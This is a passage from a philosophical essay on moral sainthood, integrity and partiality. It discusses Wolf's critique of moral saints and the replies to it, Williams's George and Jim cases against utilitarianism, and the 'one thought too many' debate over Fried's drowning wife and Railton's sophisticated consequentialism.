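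Wolf herself accepted both claims, concluding that "moral ideals do not, and need not, make the best personal ideals". She rejected the assumption that it is always better to be morally better, writing that "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral". She still thought that saints, if they existed, would be remarkably noble, and she did not say that morality requires anyone to be one. It follows from her view that a moral theory can be true even if a person who followed it perfectly would be flawed. Wolf directed this point at critics of utilitarianism and Kantianism, including Williams, who had argued from such flaws.

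Wolf said that we judge a saint's life to be lacking from the point of view of individual perfection, from which we ask what kinds of lives are good and what kinds of people it would be good to be. We do not make this judgement from the moral point of view, from which each of us is one person among others who are equally real and equally deserving of good things. The judgement is not about self-interest either, because it concerns which interests a person should have, not how to satisfy those she already has. Sainthood suits the Loving Saint's interests perfectly, since he wants nothing more than to help, but Wolf still thought that some of us would have reason to be sorry if our children turned out like him.

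Morally, Joan's music counts for something, but she is only one person among billions. From the point of view of individual perfection, her kindness also counts, but her life does not keep improving in proportion to how kind she is.

Wolf did not think that any theory could settle how much weight to give morality against other values. She wondered whether an account of people's different roles, as citizens, friends and professionals, might help, but she was pessimistic. If a theory told us how far to let morality govern our lives, we could ask why we should let that theory govern everything, just as we can ask this about morality. At some point, she thought, we have to judge without a system, and she called this "a healthy form of intuitionism".

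This leaves Singer largely unanswered. Wolf seems to have assumed that even a good personal ideal should not involve breaking moral requirements. If Singer is right that Joan must give away her £200, then she does wrong by repairing the viola, however well she plays. Wolf's position works comfortably only if much of what a saint does is supererogatory. She said that any plausible moral theory must find room for supererogation, because morality itself gives us grounds to want people to live lives that are good in other ways. An act consequentialist can agree that we should want this, because such lives add to the happiness in the world, and still insist that Joan should spend this Thursday at the shelter. So although Wolf said that she was not really criticizing utilitarianism, she did ask for room for supererogation, which its strictest form lacks, and she gave its defenders little reason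 to change it.

### Saints who did not maximize

Two years later the American philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams replied in *Saints* (1984) that real saints are nothing like this. He pointed out that Francis of Assisi was eccentric rather than bland, that Gandhi offended people by being very truthful instead of very nice, and that many people left everything to follow such figures. Saints also spend time on things they do not have to do. Albert Schweitzer, who ran a medical mission in Africa, kept a piano there and played it even before he realized that playing could help raise money. He could probably have spent that time on something morally worthier, but people do not think him less of a saint for it.

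According to Adams, Wolf combined three different conditions in her definition. Her saint makes every action as good as possible, is as morally worthy as a person can be, and has a life dominated by a commitment to others. Adams thought the condition about the person's worth comes closest to what we ordinarily mean, and someone could satisfy it without maximizing in every action. It would be odd to call someone morally imperfect for taking a half-hour nap when she could have spent the time examining her conscience.

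This disagreement is substantive, because if the best kind of person need not always do the best possible thing, a morally perfect person may still spend time playing the piano. Wolf could insist that Schweitzer would have been even better without it, but that is the point in dispute, and Adams's position seems closer to how people judge. Adams's view is less useful to an act consequentialist, who may think Schweitzer an excellent man but must count every hour at the piano as wrong unless nothing else would have done more good.

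Adams gave a religious explanation of how saints can relax. They trust in a divine goodness that is more than enough for every need, so they do not see themselves as struggling to meet endless needs with limited means. He thought that God also cares about beauty, so a saint could be a painter like Fra Angelico or a composer like Bach. Adams admitted that a saint would not have painted most of Edvard Munch's pictures. He admired them, but he would not have wanted to have that kind of unhappiness to express.

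An atheist can't use this explanation. Although Adams defended saints, he accepted Wolf's main conclusion about morality in her sense, which concerns only our regard for other people. "We ought not to make a religion of morality," he wrote, and he described complete devotion to it as idolatry.

His examples also support his case less well than he suggests, because a man can attract many followers and still lack something his family had reason to want. In *Strangers Drowning*, MacFarquhar (2016) notes that Francis was brutal to his parents and Gandhi to his wife. Gandhi believed that anyone seeking goodness must give up close friendships, because loyalty to a friend might lead him to do wrong. George Orwell found this repellent, and doubted that the ordinary person is "a failed saint" who simply found the standard too hard. Wolf quoted the same essay to support her own view.

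### Paul Farmer

In *What Moral Saints Look Like*, Carbonell (2009) based her reply on one man, the American doctor Paul Farmer, whom Tracy Kidder portrayed in *Mountains Beyond Mountains* (2003). Farmer built a clinic in rural Haiti, treated thousands of very poor patients himself, took no salary from his organisation and slept no more than four hours a night. He was also funny, often darkly. When a patient paid him with milk in a dirty green bottle, he thanked her warmly in Creole, then told Kidder in English that he couldn't wait to drink it. He called his patients "the shafted". In Cuba he said he would give two speeches, one for clinicians and the other on "why life sucks".

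If Farmer was a saint, Wolf was wrong to think that saints can't be sarcastic. Carbonell argues that sarcasm requires some pessimism about how things usually turn out, but not resignation, and Farmer kept treating patients whom public health experts had given up on. She also doubts that a saint must think well of everyone. A person who thinks well of people who don't deserve it will trust the wrong ones and so do less good. These points seem right, and they rebut most of what Wolf said about saints being dull or bland.

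The problem of time remains. Carbonell concedes that Farmer cultivated hobbies far less than Wolf thinks a well-rounded life requires. Most of his pleasures, such as travel and foreign languages, were by-products of his work, though he also watched an occasional action film and read *People* magazine in airports. She replies that his life was far from barren without the other pursuits Wolf values, so they disagree about how much those pursuits matter.

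Farmer did not maximize either. He sent a Haitian boy to Boston for surgery at great expense, signed over an entire pay cheque to a patient facing eviction, and gift-wrapped a six-pack of beer for a homeless alcoholic at Christmas. Carbonell sees these gestures as part of his charm, but on the strictest version of Wolf's definition they disqualify him as a moral saint, since the money could probably have done more good elsewhere. Carbonell acknowledges that many of her criticisms of Wolf may "fall flat" if Wolf meant a person who responds only to moral reasons, because such a person would indeed be robotic. She doubts that Wolf meant this, because a saint is supposed to be a human being with a human psychology.

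Carbonell also explains why Wolf's picture still seems plausible. A person can care about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call caring about morality *de dicto*. He can also care *de re*, about the particular things that are in fact right, such as curing tuberculosis. Someone who says his passion in life is morality sounds cold and is probably thinking about how good he looks, but nobody minds if he says his passion is curing tuberculosis. Carbonell allows that a good person may have both kinds of concern, but thinks Wolf's saint is irritating because he has only the first.

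This removes the saint's self-righteousness but does less to answer Wolf's claim that his other desires are demoted. Farmer told Kidder that if he did not work so hard, "someone will die who doesn't have to". He was thinking about his patients, not his own goodness, but he gave sleep and clean shirts no more weight against his work than Wolf's saint gave the fishing trip.

### The candy apple

Carbonell finally argues that Wolf's saint defeats his own aims. He allows himself none of the pleasures that keep people sane, so he will burn out, and he wastes time working out which action is best when he could be helping someone. Carbonell draws on the philosopher Peter Railton to describe a "sophisticated" saint who does not assess each action separately. Such a saint can play golf because she enjoys it, and will do more good over her lifetime as a result.

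MacFarquhar's *Should We Care For Strangers* describes Julia Wise, a young American altruist who believed she was not entitled to care more for herself than for anyone else. At an orchard, Wise wanted a candy apple, and her fiancé, Jeff Kaufman, bought it for her. That night he told her he was thinking of giving part of his salary to charity. She realized the price of the apple might have gone towards a mosquito net for a child, and she cried for so long that he began to cry too.

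They decided that she could not spend her life measuring every purchase by the mosquito nets the money could buy, so they agreed that each of them would have $38 a week for clothes, transport and treats. Kaufman ruled that they could neither save this money nor give it away, so buying an apple with it would take nothing from anyone. The couple still gave far more than most people do. In 2012 they spent $12,107 on themselves and donated $49,933, and by 2014 their donations had reached $127,556.

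Wise decided to stop justifying each purchase within her allowance by comparing it with the good the money could do, a decision Wolf said a saint would never make. On the strictest definition, she was therefore not a saint. But if the allowance kept her sane enough to give for decades, it is hard to see what a morally better person would have done instead. The allowance also partly answers Wolf's complaint about conditional love. Wise had a moral reason for setting it, but when deciding how to spend it, she could want an apple simply because she liked apples.

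Wise doesn't fit Wolf's account of the Rational Saint's motives very well either. MacFarquhar reports that Wise took no pleasure in giving and regarded it as a plain duty, like not stealing. But she loved ice cream, fireworks and making elaborate hats out of scraps. She had suffered from depression, which might suggest the self-hatred that Wolf suspected, though MacFarquhar says it had made her unusually aware of other people's suffering. Self-hatred isn't needed to explain her sacrifices, because she believed, with good reason, that the money could save lives.

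Even so, $38 a week covers only small pleasures. If all were well with the world, Wise would have liked to live on a farm, keep animals and grow pumpkins and sunflowers. Carbonell's sophisticated saint can have as much leisure as she needs to keep working, but for some people that will be much less than a serious interest requires. Joan, for example, might stay sane with one concert a month.

### Whether anyone should want such a life

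Carbonell's most direct answer to Wolf is that she would like to be more like Farmer. He once said that a packet of peanuts and some Bloody Mary mix would do for a meal on a plane, and she writes that this made her wish she were motivated enough to live on airline snacks, even for a day. MacFarquhar also admired the people she wrote about. In *Larissa MacFarquhar on Getting Inside Someone's Head*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in 2018, she said that her admiration was wholehearted and that other people's hostility had surprised her. When she described people who had given a kidney to a stranger, listeners asked whether the donors were mentally ill. In the Kirkus Reviews article *Larissa MacFarquhar*, she said she had wanted to find out whether such ambivalence was justified, and her instinct was that it was not.

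Her book is less one-sided than that. She compares the life of an extreme altruist to a mountain or a rough sea, which inspires awe and a feeling that one would not survive there for long. She objects to Wolf's remark that morality is not a suitable object of passion. A passion for goodness, she argues, resembles a passion for God, which people did not use to find strange. Adams had called the same resemblance idolatry. In a passage that Sasaki quotes in a review, she writes that such people lack "not happiness but innocence", since they can't forget what their pleasures may take from someone else.

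Some of the people MacFarquhar profiles in *Strangers Drowning* came to share Wolf's doubts. A separately published excerpt describes Dorothy, a nurse who became a campaigner against poverty and nuclear weapons. After years of protests and jail, Dorothy decided she disliked the people around her, who were serious all the time and couldn't have fun. She kept helping others, though, and moved to Nicaragua to work with poor women. A joyless way of doing good had worn her out, which is a narrower complaint than Wolf's.

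Ryan argues that Wolf overrates nonmoral values and never says clearly where they begin. A person who travels the world housing the homeless and teaching children to read may live more adventurously than someone who stays at home with an oboe, which is a fair criticism of Wolf's word "barren". He also complains that Wolf divided saints into two kinds and then attacked a mixture of both, but this overlooks her separate criticisms of the Loving Saint's easy sacrifices and the Rational Saint's self-denial. His best argument is that saints are valuable to the rest of us. If a woman on a train gives $20 to a beggar, the man beside her may be moved to give $10, and on a larger scale saints show people that more is possible than they had thought. Ryan is willing to grant that sainthood may not be a personal ideal for everyone, and to defend it as something a society should want.

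Wolf could accept nearly all of this. She never denied that saints do great good, and people can be grateful for firefighters without wanting to be one. But if the term "moral saint" covers people like Farmer, his example makes it hard to accept her stronger conclusion, that it is good not to be one. Carbonell wants to be more like him, and because Wolf relies on intuition to judge between ideals, she has no theory to show that Carbonell is mistaken. The weaker conclusion requires only that other lives are as good to aim at. Farmer's example gives Joan no reason to think her quartet is a second-rate ambition, provided that she does no wrong by going to rehearsal.

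## Integrity: Williams's argument from George and Jim

Under act consequentialism, Joan does wrong whenever she goes to rehearsal while the shelter needs her more. Wolf did not need to dispute that verdict, because she objected to the saint as an ideal. Williams objected to what Joan would have to think of her own projects to accept the verdict. He made his case in his half of *Utilitarianism* (1973), a short book in which J. J. C. Smart defended act utilitarianism and Williams attacked it. His two examples, George and Jim, have become more famous than the argument they illustrate. Williams thought the utilitarian advice to Jim was probably right, though readers often suppose he thought it wrong for both men.

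### A job and a gun

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health rules out many jobs, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the work will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. He is making the offer partly because this man's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

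Jim is on a botanical expedition when he finds twenty people tied up against a wall in the square of a small South American town, facing armed men. The captain explains that his men are about to shoot these inhabitants, chosen at random, as a warning after recent protests. To honour a foreign visitor, he invites Jim to shoot one of them and promises to release the other nineteen if he does. If Jim declines, a man called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim considers seizing a gun, but that would only get everyone killed, himself included. The captives and the other villagers beg him to accept.

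Williams expected a utilitarian to say that George should obviously take the job and Jim should obviously shoot. He thought the answer about George was wrong and the answer about Jim was probably right, but not obviously so. *On the Wrong Track*, a paper on moral psychology, explains that he wanted Jim's decision to be agonizing, not different. The paper cites one experiment in which strong emotional reactions followed utilitarian judgements and another that linked such judgements with guilt. People can evidently give the utilitarian's answer and still find it hard to live with. Williams objects that, for a utilitarian, this difficulty has almost no bearing on what Jim should do.

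### What Jim's feelings are worth

A utilitarian might try to explain the difficulty by counting more consequences: Jim may have nightmares for years, and George may come to despise himself. Williams doubted that such effects could change the result. Jim's nightmares are one man's suffering, set against nineteen lives. George's misery would be a larger share of what is at stake in his case, but if taking the job is best apart from his guilt, then by utilitarian standards he has done nothing wrong and his guilt is a mistake.

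Williams thought there was a strong argument for giving feelings like George's guilt no weight. He imagined a society so prejudiced that most citizens find even the sight of a small, harmless minority disagreeable. If that discomfort counts, it could justify removing the minority. To avoid this result, a utilitarian has to ignore distress that people feel only because they hold views he considers irrational, and that includes George's guilt.

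This argument is not conclusive, because a utilitarian can count George's guilt as real pain while hoping to cure him of it. But his reason to refuse would then depend on how bad he would feel, and a pill that prevented the guilt would remove the reason. George's own objection is that nobody should be developing these weapons, and he would think so with or without the pill.

### How a stranger's plans decide what George must do

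Williams's main argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Consequentialism attaches value to states of affairs, and it makes no difference in itself who brings them about.
2. Negative responsibility follows, so a person answers even for what other people do if he could have prevented it.
3. What he ought to do therefore depends on everybody else's projects, including harmful ones that he is in a position to frustrate.
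4. His own projects enter the calculation on the same terms as other people's, and he must drop them whenever the total comes out against them.
5. Some of his projects are commitments. He has built his life around them and his actions flow from them, so he cannot treat them in this way.
6. It is therefore absurd to demand that he should, and the demand attacks his integrity in the literal sense of his wholeness.

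Williams did not deny that Jim would bear some responsibility if he refused. The relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him that he might have prevented the deaths. But Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. Williams objected to describing Pedro as a means through which Jim affects the world, because Pedro has intentions of his own. He based this objection on the distinction between one person's projects and another's, rather than the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which he considered important but too unclear to settle hard cases.

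The third step is easiest to see with George. Suppose that the zealous rival takes a post elsewhere and the next candidate is lazy. The best outcome may now be for George to refuse the job and let the lazy candidate slow the research. His duty would then have reversed, even though his view of chemical weapons had not changed. Changes of circumstance can alter people's duties on most moral views, but Williams's point is that under utilitarianism George's opposition to the weapons has no special standing in his own decision. He becomes a channel between everyone's projects, as input, and the best available decision, as output.

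Williams used "project" broadly, for anything from wanting food to hating injustice. A commitment is a project with which a person deeply identifies, and its object may be a person, a cause, an institution, a career or even the pursuit of danger. He argued that utilitarians need people to have projects besides the utilitarian one. If five friends each want only to eat wherever the others would like to eat, they will never choose a restaurant. At least one of them has to want a particular kind of food. Similarly, utilitarians can aim to satisfy people's projects as far as possible only if people have other projects to satisfy. Williams added that people with commitments may well be happier than people without them. Yet a utilitarian has to regard his own commitments as "one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one".

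### Four ways to read the objection

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with asking this of anyone, and each interpretation of the objection requires a different claim to be true.

| Reading | The charge against utilitarianism | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | It tells George or Jim to do the wrong thing | At least one verdict is false, and we can be surer of that than of the theory |
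| Alienation | It cuts people off from their own acts and convictions | Nobody can decide impartially and still act on his own convictions |
| Unfair cost | It takes away what people's lives are about | Morality may take only so much from a person, and utilitarianism takes more |
| Psychological impossibility | Nobody who accepts it can be committed to anything | A commitment rules out the readiness to drop it that utilitarianism requires, and this counts against the theory |

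R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who had taught Williams at Oxford, read the cases as counterexamples, but they are weak ones. Williams accepted the utilitarian answer in Jim's case, and George's will persuade only readers who already think he should refuse. Many of them will change their minds if the rival's extra zeal is likely to lead to a thousand deaths. A utilitarian can also say that revulsion at such weapons is an excellent habit that misleads George in this case.

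Williams himself later denied that the stories of George and Jim get their force by setting an intuition against a principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him. So proving that George ought to take the job would not answer Williams, who was also asking what sort of considerations should lead George to that conclusion.

### Acting on one's own convictions

Jim's horror at shooting a captive is unpleasant, but it also expresses his belief that doing so would be wrong. If he weighs it only as an unpleasant experience, he can no longer use it to work out what he believes. Williams described this as coming to see one's moral feelings as happenings outside one's moral self. Marshall (2025), a master's thesis, argues that the real objection is that impartial theories alienate people in this way from their own ethical judgements about their projects and relationships,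 not from mere private desires. On this reading, it would matter little if George gave up a hobby for the general good, but it would be serious for him to set aside his judgement about the weapons as though it gave him no reason to refuse.

The natural reply is that a utilitarian can make the general good his own project. If George concludes that he can save lives by working slowly in the laboratory, he takes the job out of conviction. Julia Wise, who cried over the price of a candy apple, gave her money away because she believed that she should. Williams had said that the utilitarian project would be empty if there were no others, but those other projects need not be the utilitarian's own. Wise's project has content because the children who need mosquito nets want to live.

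This reply seems to work for sincere utilitarians. It does not help George as Williams described him, because he isn't a utilitarian. But any morality will alienate a person who obeys it without believing it. A man brought up to avenge his brother will feel just as divided if he obeys a rule against killing that he doesn't accept, and nobody takes that as evidence against the rule. Alienation would count against utilitarianism only if nobody could accept the theory wholeheartedly.

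Williams did believe something close to this. He argued that nobody can step outside his own life and assess everything he cares about from no point of view. The encyclopedia entry raises the doubt that people have always asked each other "How would you like it?" without attempting anything so strange. It answers on Williams's behalf that this ordinary impartiality is one consideration among many, whereas utilitarians make impartiality the standard for all the others. The difference is real, but Williams and the utilitarians disagree precisely about whether impartiality should be that standard, and George's discomfort can't settle the question.

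### The captain's integrity

A person committed to a bad project can also have integrity. The captain may have built his life around the regime, and a demand that he release the prisoners would alienate him from his deepest convictions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* accepts that people of integrity may act immorally. *Integrity and Fragmentation* goes further and argues, against Williams, that commitment to our projects, however authentic, cannot by itself give our lives meaning and value, and that we also have to bring those projects into line with values we did not create.

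This is not a serious problem for Williams, because he did not hold that people may do whatever their commitments require. He said that his remarks about integrity do not in themselves solve practical dilemmas. He claimed that a theory misdescribes how people act if it treats their convictions only as sources of satisfaction. That could be true of the captain, and he would still be a murderer. Williams was also not proposing integrity as a further good for utilitarians to add to the total, so his argument does not require them to count the captain's integrity.

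Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of teaching notes, points out that Williams offers George little guidance beyond advice to consult his commitments. Utilitarians will say that George should also ask whether those commitments are worth having, and that only the utilitarian principle can answer this. The first claim is hard to deny, but the second doesn't follow from it. George can ask whether his opposition to chemical weapons is sound by thinking about how the weapons kill and whom they are likely to kill, without treating his opposition as one satisfaction among others.

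### Ashford and a world of emergencies

On the third reading, integrity concerns how much morality requires people to give up. *Consequentialism, Integrity, and Ordinary Morality* describes an "Integrity Explanation" of why people need not maximize the good, which is that morality must make room for the projects they value most deeply, and perhaps for trivial interests too. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who defended a permission to favour one's own projects, read Williams's objection this way.

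The most striking feature of both examples, however, is that each man would have to act against something he believes. George would gain a salary, a rested wife and happier children by taking the job. Jim would have to fire one shot, and could then go back to his plants. Acting against his beliefs would be each man's main sacrifice, but calling it a sacrifice leaves open why it should matter more than a comparable amount of misery from any other source. Explaining the objection in terms of sacrifice fits Joan and her viola much better.

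Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, gave the best-known reply to the objection that utilitarianism requires people to give up too much. She argued that integrity, if it is worth valuing, already commits people to very demanding obligations, because it requires a person to be morally decent and not merely to feel at one with herself. Under any plausible morality, including Williams's own, a decent person must put her projects aside in an emergency. If a child is drowning beside the concert hall, Joan must miss the concert. But as the world is now, there is always somebody whose life a person like Joan could save. Every plausible morality therefore threatens her projects, and it is hard to explain under any of them how she might avoid the conflict. Ashford counts it as a strength of utilitarianism that it makes this conflict explicit. She adds that the conflict isn't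 permanent, because people could create a world in which utilitarian duties would seldom interfere seriously with anyone's projects.

Ashford's argument depends on treating distant poverty as the same kind of emergency as the drowning child. *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* replies that the obligation to rescue a particular person immediately is not a good model for general obligations to humanity. Timmerman's case of Lisa and the ponds raised a similar doubt. Still, Ashford seems right that Williams's defenders can't treat heavy demands as a fault of utilitarianism alone. A morality that lets Joan ignore every preventable death that isn't in front of her needs a defence beyond her love of music.

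The reply is less effective against other readings. An emergency can take Joan away from the quartet without changing how she regards it, just as a surgeon called away from her daughter's wedding need not see the wedding as one use of the afternoon among others. Ashford's better world would have far less poverty, but it would not protect George either. As long as it had weapons laboratories and ambitious chemists, someone could still offer him the same job.

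### Whether a utilitarian can be committed to anything

The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh argued in 2023 that the objection is best understood as a claim about psychology. A person committed to a project cannot regard it impartially or as dispensable, but anyone who accepts utilitarianism has to regard all projects, including their own, in those ways. A person who accepts utilitarianism therefore cannot have commitments.

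The Pomona notes give the example of a father who is committed to caring for his son, not for children in general, even though his son is not the neediest child in the world. If he thought caring for his son was no more important than anybody else's project, he would not really be committed to it.

"Dispensable" needs qualifying, since people do give up things they are committed to, and Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. Whether a commitment is dispensable in the relevant sense depends on which possibilities a person is prepared to consider. A committed husband does not reconsider his marriage whenever he meets a woman lonelier than his wife. Extreme pressure might force him to consider leaving, but he would then have to think in a way that was foreign to him. Such thinking is never foreign to a utilitarian, because he is always open to the possibility that some other arrangement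 would do more good.

This reading fits Williams's words, since he asked how a man could come to regard a project at the centre of his life as dispensable. But its first premise is an empirical claim that examples like these don't establish. Despite her impartiality, Wise married Kaufman and planned her life with him. Either she was committed to him and still accepted an impartial ethics, or she did not accept it as thoroughly as the second premise requires. A utilitarian can use the second possibility by keeping his criterion of right out of his thoughts about his wife, if he finds that this does more good. Williams doubted that anyone could separate living his life from justifying it from the outside in this way.

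If Venkatesh's argument succeeds, it shows that nobody can be both a thorough utilitarian and a committed person, but it does not show which of the two to give up. Venkatesh suggests that utilitarians should accept this conclusion. People's projects depend on one another, and someone who will never consider setting aside his own project for others may be failing to take seriously the people who make it possible. Commitment in Williams's sense would then be less attractive than it sounds.

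It also doesn't help Williams much if commitments make people happier, because a utilitarian cares about total happiness. Venkatesh borrows a case in which a child falls through thin ice while several adults stand around a pond. One adult should go out to her, but if they all went, the ice would break and endanger everyone. Similarly, a world without commitments might be wretched, but it could still be best for one more person to give hers up and attend to others.

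### Clean hands

If Jim refuses, twenty people will die instead of one, and he can tell himself that he killed nobody. To many readers this looks like self-indulgence. Williams called this charge a powerful weapon, which non-utilitarians can use too. In 1973 he answered that it can't persuade Jim in the way utilitarians want. To accept it, Jim must regard his revulsion as squeamishness, an unpleasant feeling that he ought to put up with. But his revulsion expresses the thought that shooting the man would be wrong, and he can't test whether that thought is true by treating it as a feeling. If he already sees his revulsion as a utilitarian does, he doesn't need the charge to persuade him.

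In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981), Williams returned to the charge of self-indulgence and located the fault in treating one's own virtue as a kind of possession. A person is self-indulgent if he cares about being generous when he should be caring about the people who need help. George would be guilty of it if he refused the job in order to remain the kind of man who refuses such jobs, but not if he refused because of what nerve gas does to people, since he would then not be thinking about himself. On this view, a person shows integrity by acting on whatever he cares about most deeply, and integrity is not itself a motive.

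That clears George, but Jim's case is more difficult. Williams asked how far a powerful objection to killing people is simply an objection to their being killed. To the extent that it is, Jim's conviction gives him a reason to shoot, because nineteen people will live if he does. To refuse, he would have to care about something besides the captives' lives, most likely his own part in ending one. Williams remarked that George's wife has some reason to be interested in George's integrity, but that the captives, quite properly, have no interest in Jim's.

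Williams also wondered how much it matters that the people in Jim's square are actual and present, while people at risk elsewhere may be distant, future or hypothetical. Even a utilitarian who, like Singer, gives distance no weight can recognize that Jim knows almost exactly what will happen if he refuses, whereas George has only an older colleague's guess about how hard the man who takes the job instead will work.

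## One thought too many: love and impartial justification

In Williams's earlier examples, George and Jim each find the act with the best consequences repugnant. His 1976 essay *Persons, Character and Morality*, aimed mainly at philosophers influenced by Kant, discusses a case from the American legal philosopher Charles Fried in which impartial morality permits a man to do exactly what he wants. Williams objects to the idea that the man needs this permission.

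### Fried's drowning wife

A man's wife and a stranger are drowning, in equal danger, and he can save only one of them. Fried thought it absurd to make the man toss a coin, and he tried to show that saving his wife is fair to the stranger. According to the philosopher Daniel Callcut, Fried's idea was that the man may act on a partial reason once impartial reasons favour neither person. Chance has already served as a lottery, since the stranger's spouse might just as easily have been the one on deck. Fried restricted this answer to rescuers with no official position, so it would not cover a ship's captain.

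Williams objected to the suggestion that the man's preference needs a moral principle to make it legitimate, not to the rescue itself. The man's wife might have hoped that his motivating thought, fully spelled out, would be that she was his wife. If he was also moved by the thought that a man may save his wife in situations of this kind, he had one thought too many.

### Ground projects

Williams connected this remark with a claim about why people go on living. People have some desires only because they expect to be alive. A man who expects to see next winter wants a warm coat for it, but wanting the coat gives him no reason to live until then. Other desires, which Williams called categorical, help to settle whether to go on living at all. A ground project is a commitment built on such desires that gives a person's life much of its meaning. It need not be selfish and may even require self-sacrifice.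 Most people have several, so losing one does not usually leave them with nothing to live for.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ground projects, including deep attachments to particular people, give us our reasons to go on living.
2. A person without any would have no reason to care about the world, and so no reason to care about morality.
3. Deep attachments lead people to act in ways that do not express an impartial view and may conflict with it.
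4. Therefore impartial morality cannot reasonably require these attachments to give way every time, because it would be asking people to give up what makes them care about it.

The second premise is too strong. A man who no longer minds whether he lives can still see that he must not drive home drunk, and may take a taxi for that reason alone. Williams could more plausibly claim only that moral concern seldom lasts in someone who cares about nothing else. But then the argument would show that people need some attachments, not that they may put any particular attachment before morality.

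Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, added that people often form their ground projects in youth, under the influence of family and class, and lose some autonomy if they never examine them. He pointed out that women's demands for equality disrupted many men's ground projects. The men's loss may have been real, but Railton thought the new opportunities for women could outweigh it.

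### On the jetty and afterwards

I will call the man Martin and his wife Ruth. Philosophers disagree about when it would be one thought too many for Martin to consider whether he is permitted to save Ruth.

Hardly anyone defends the idea that Martin should think about the impartial justification for saving his wife while he pulls off his shoes on the jetty. Troy Jollimore, a philosopher who writes on love, goes further and holds that the fact that she is his wife should drive everything else from his mind. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes the philosopher Raja Halwani's reply that this sounds terrible. Halwani accepts that a husband should be moved by his wife's danger, but not that it should silence every other thought. This seems right, since Martin should still be able to notice a toddler about to fall off the jetty as he runs past. Williams had made the milder claim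 that the explanation "she was my wife" should silence comment from other people.

If Williams's objection applied only to emergencies like Martin's, it would do impartial ethics little harm. A utilitarian or a Kantian can agree that Martin should not stop to consider principles, and still hold that an impartial principle makes the rescue right. Martin could also be committed to acting only as such principles allow, and could consult them whenever he had time. This narrow reading is therefore compatible with nearly everything impartial theorists want to say about morality's authority over love.

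Alternatively, Martin thinks only of Ruth, but he would not have swum to her if he had believed it was wrong. His action then depends on his believing it is permitted, even though he doesn't think about this at the time. Or he asks himself a week later whether he was right to leave the other man.

Susan Wolf argued for a wider reading in *One Thought Too Many: Love, Morality, and the Ordering of Commitment* (2012). She held that the thought can be out of place even when there is plenty of time for it, because the problem is how a person orders his commitments. If Martin is unconditionally committed to impartial morality, he loves Ruth only within the limits it sets, whether he is in an armchair or on the jetty. Wolf denied that an ideal person must have decided in advance to put morality first whenever it conflicts with love, though she did not want people to care little about morality. According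 to *The Variety of Values*, a review of her collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also objected on practical grounds that if morality overrides everything else, people lose the freedom to live lives they find rewarding and become less inclined to respect its demands.

Williams's essay supports the wide reading. A motivating thought that is "fully spelled out" must include more than what a man thinks in the moment he acts. Fried was offering a justification for readers to consider at leisure, and Williams still thought it was one thought too many. He also concluded that deep attachments always carry some risk of offending against the impartial view, and Martin cannot remove that risk by postponing his moral thinking until after the rescue.

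But the wide reading should not rule out all reflection afterwards. Callcut asks what place the stranger has in the rescuer's thoughts, and Martin would be callous if he never thought about the drowned man again. When he lies awake, he may be thinking about the man's family, or wondering whether he could have reached both the man and Ruth. Ruth has no reason to mind that, though she would if he were checking whether he had been entitled to save her, and were ready to regret it if he found that he had not.

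### Stocker's hospital visitor

Michael Stocker, another American philosopher, published a similar case in the same year that involves friendship and no emergency. A patient, bored and restless after a long illness, warmly thanks Smith for coming across town to see him. Smith replies that he is only doing his duty. The patient takes this for modesty at first, but as they talk he realizes that Smith means it literally. Smith came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more, and not because they are friends.

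Martin might add a thought about permission to his love for Ruth, but affection is not among Smith's reasons at all. Smith's case therefore shows that a friend must be moved by his friend. Since duty is Smith's motive for visiting, the case does not show that a moral condition in the background would spoil the visit.

In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Stocker (1976) used cases like this to pose a dilemma. If people are moved by what modern theories treat as valuable, they will miss friendship and love, which are among the most valuable things. If they are moved by their friends instead, their motives will not match their values. Stocker compared this mismatch to schizophrenia, in the popular sense of a split mind, and thought that a good life needs harmony between motives and values.

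The split seems less serious than its name suggests. A man may join a choir because his doctor recommends it for his lungs, and then sing because he loves the music. His health explains why he attends, but he need not think about it while he sings, and this does not seem unhealthy. Stocker needs to show that love and friendship cannot work in the same way.

### Juan's extra trip

Railton tried to show that they can. He began with John, who is rather like Smith. When a friend admires how John looks after his wife, Anne, John says that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows better than anyone what Anne needs. He adds that he is fond of her and gets a lot of satisfaction from looking after her. Railton thought Anne might be justified in feeling hurt, because John seems to look at her, their marriage and even his own affection from a distance.

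Railton compared the problem to that of a tennis player so anxious to win that he plays badly. A coach tells him to think less about his performance and more about the game. He gradually comes to love tennis for its own sake, and he wins more often. He would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse. Yet his love of the game is real, and he does not have to hide from himself that he still wants to win.

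To apply this to morality, Railton distinguished subjective consequentialism, which is a decision procedure for every choice, from objective consequentialism, which is only a criterion of right action. A sophisticated consequentialist tries to meet the objective criterion by adopting whatever character and ways of thinking bring him closest to it, including love for particular people.

In Railton's example, a friend asks Juan why he does so much for his wife, Linda. Juan says that he loves her and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. The friend then asks about all the needier people he could be helping. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a relationship like his and Linda's, and that nobody could if everyone kept asking who had the greatest need. He usually acts out of love, with no thought of doing right, but he would try to lead a different sort of life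 if he thought his own was morally indefensible.

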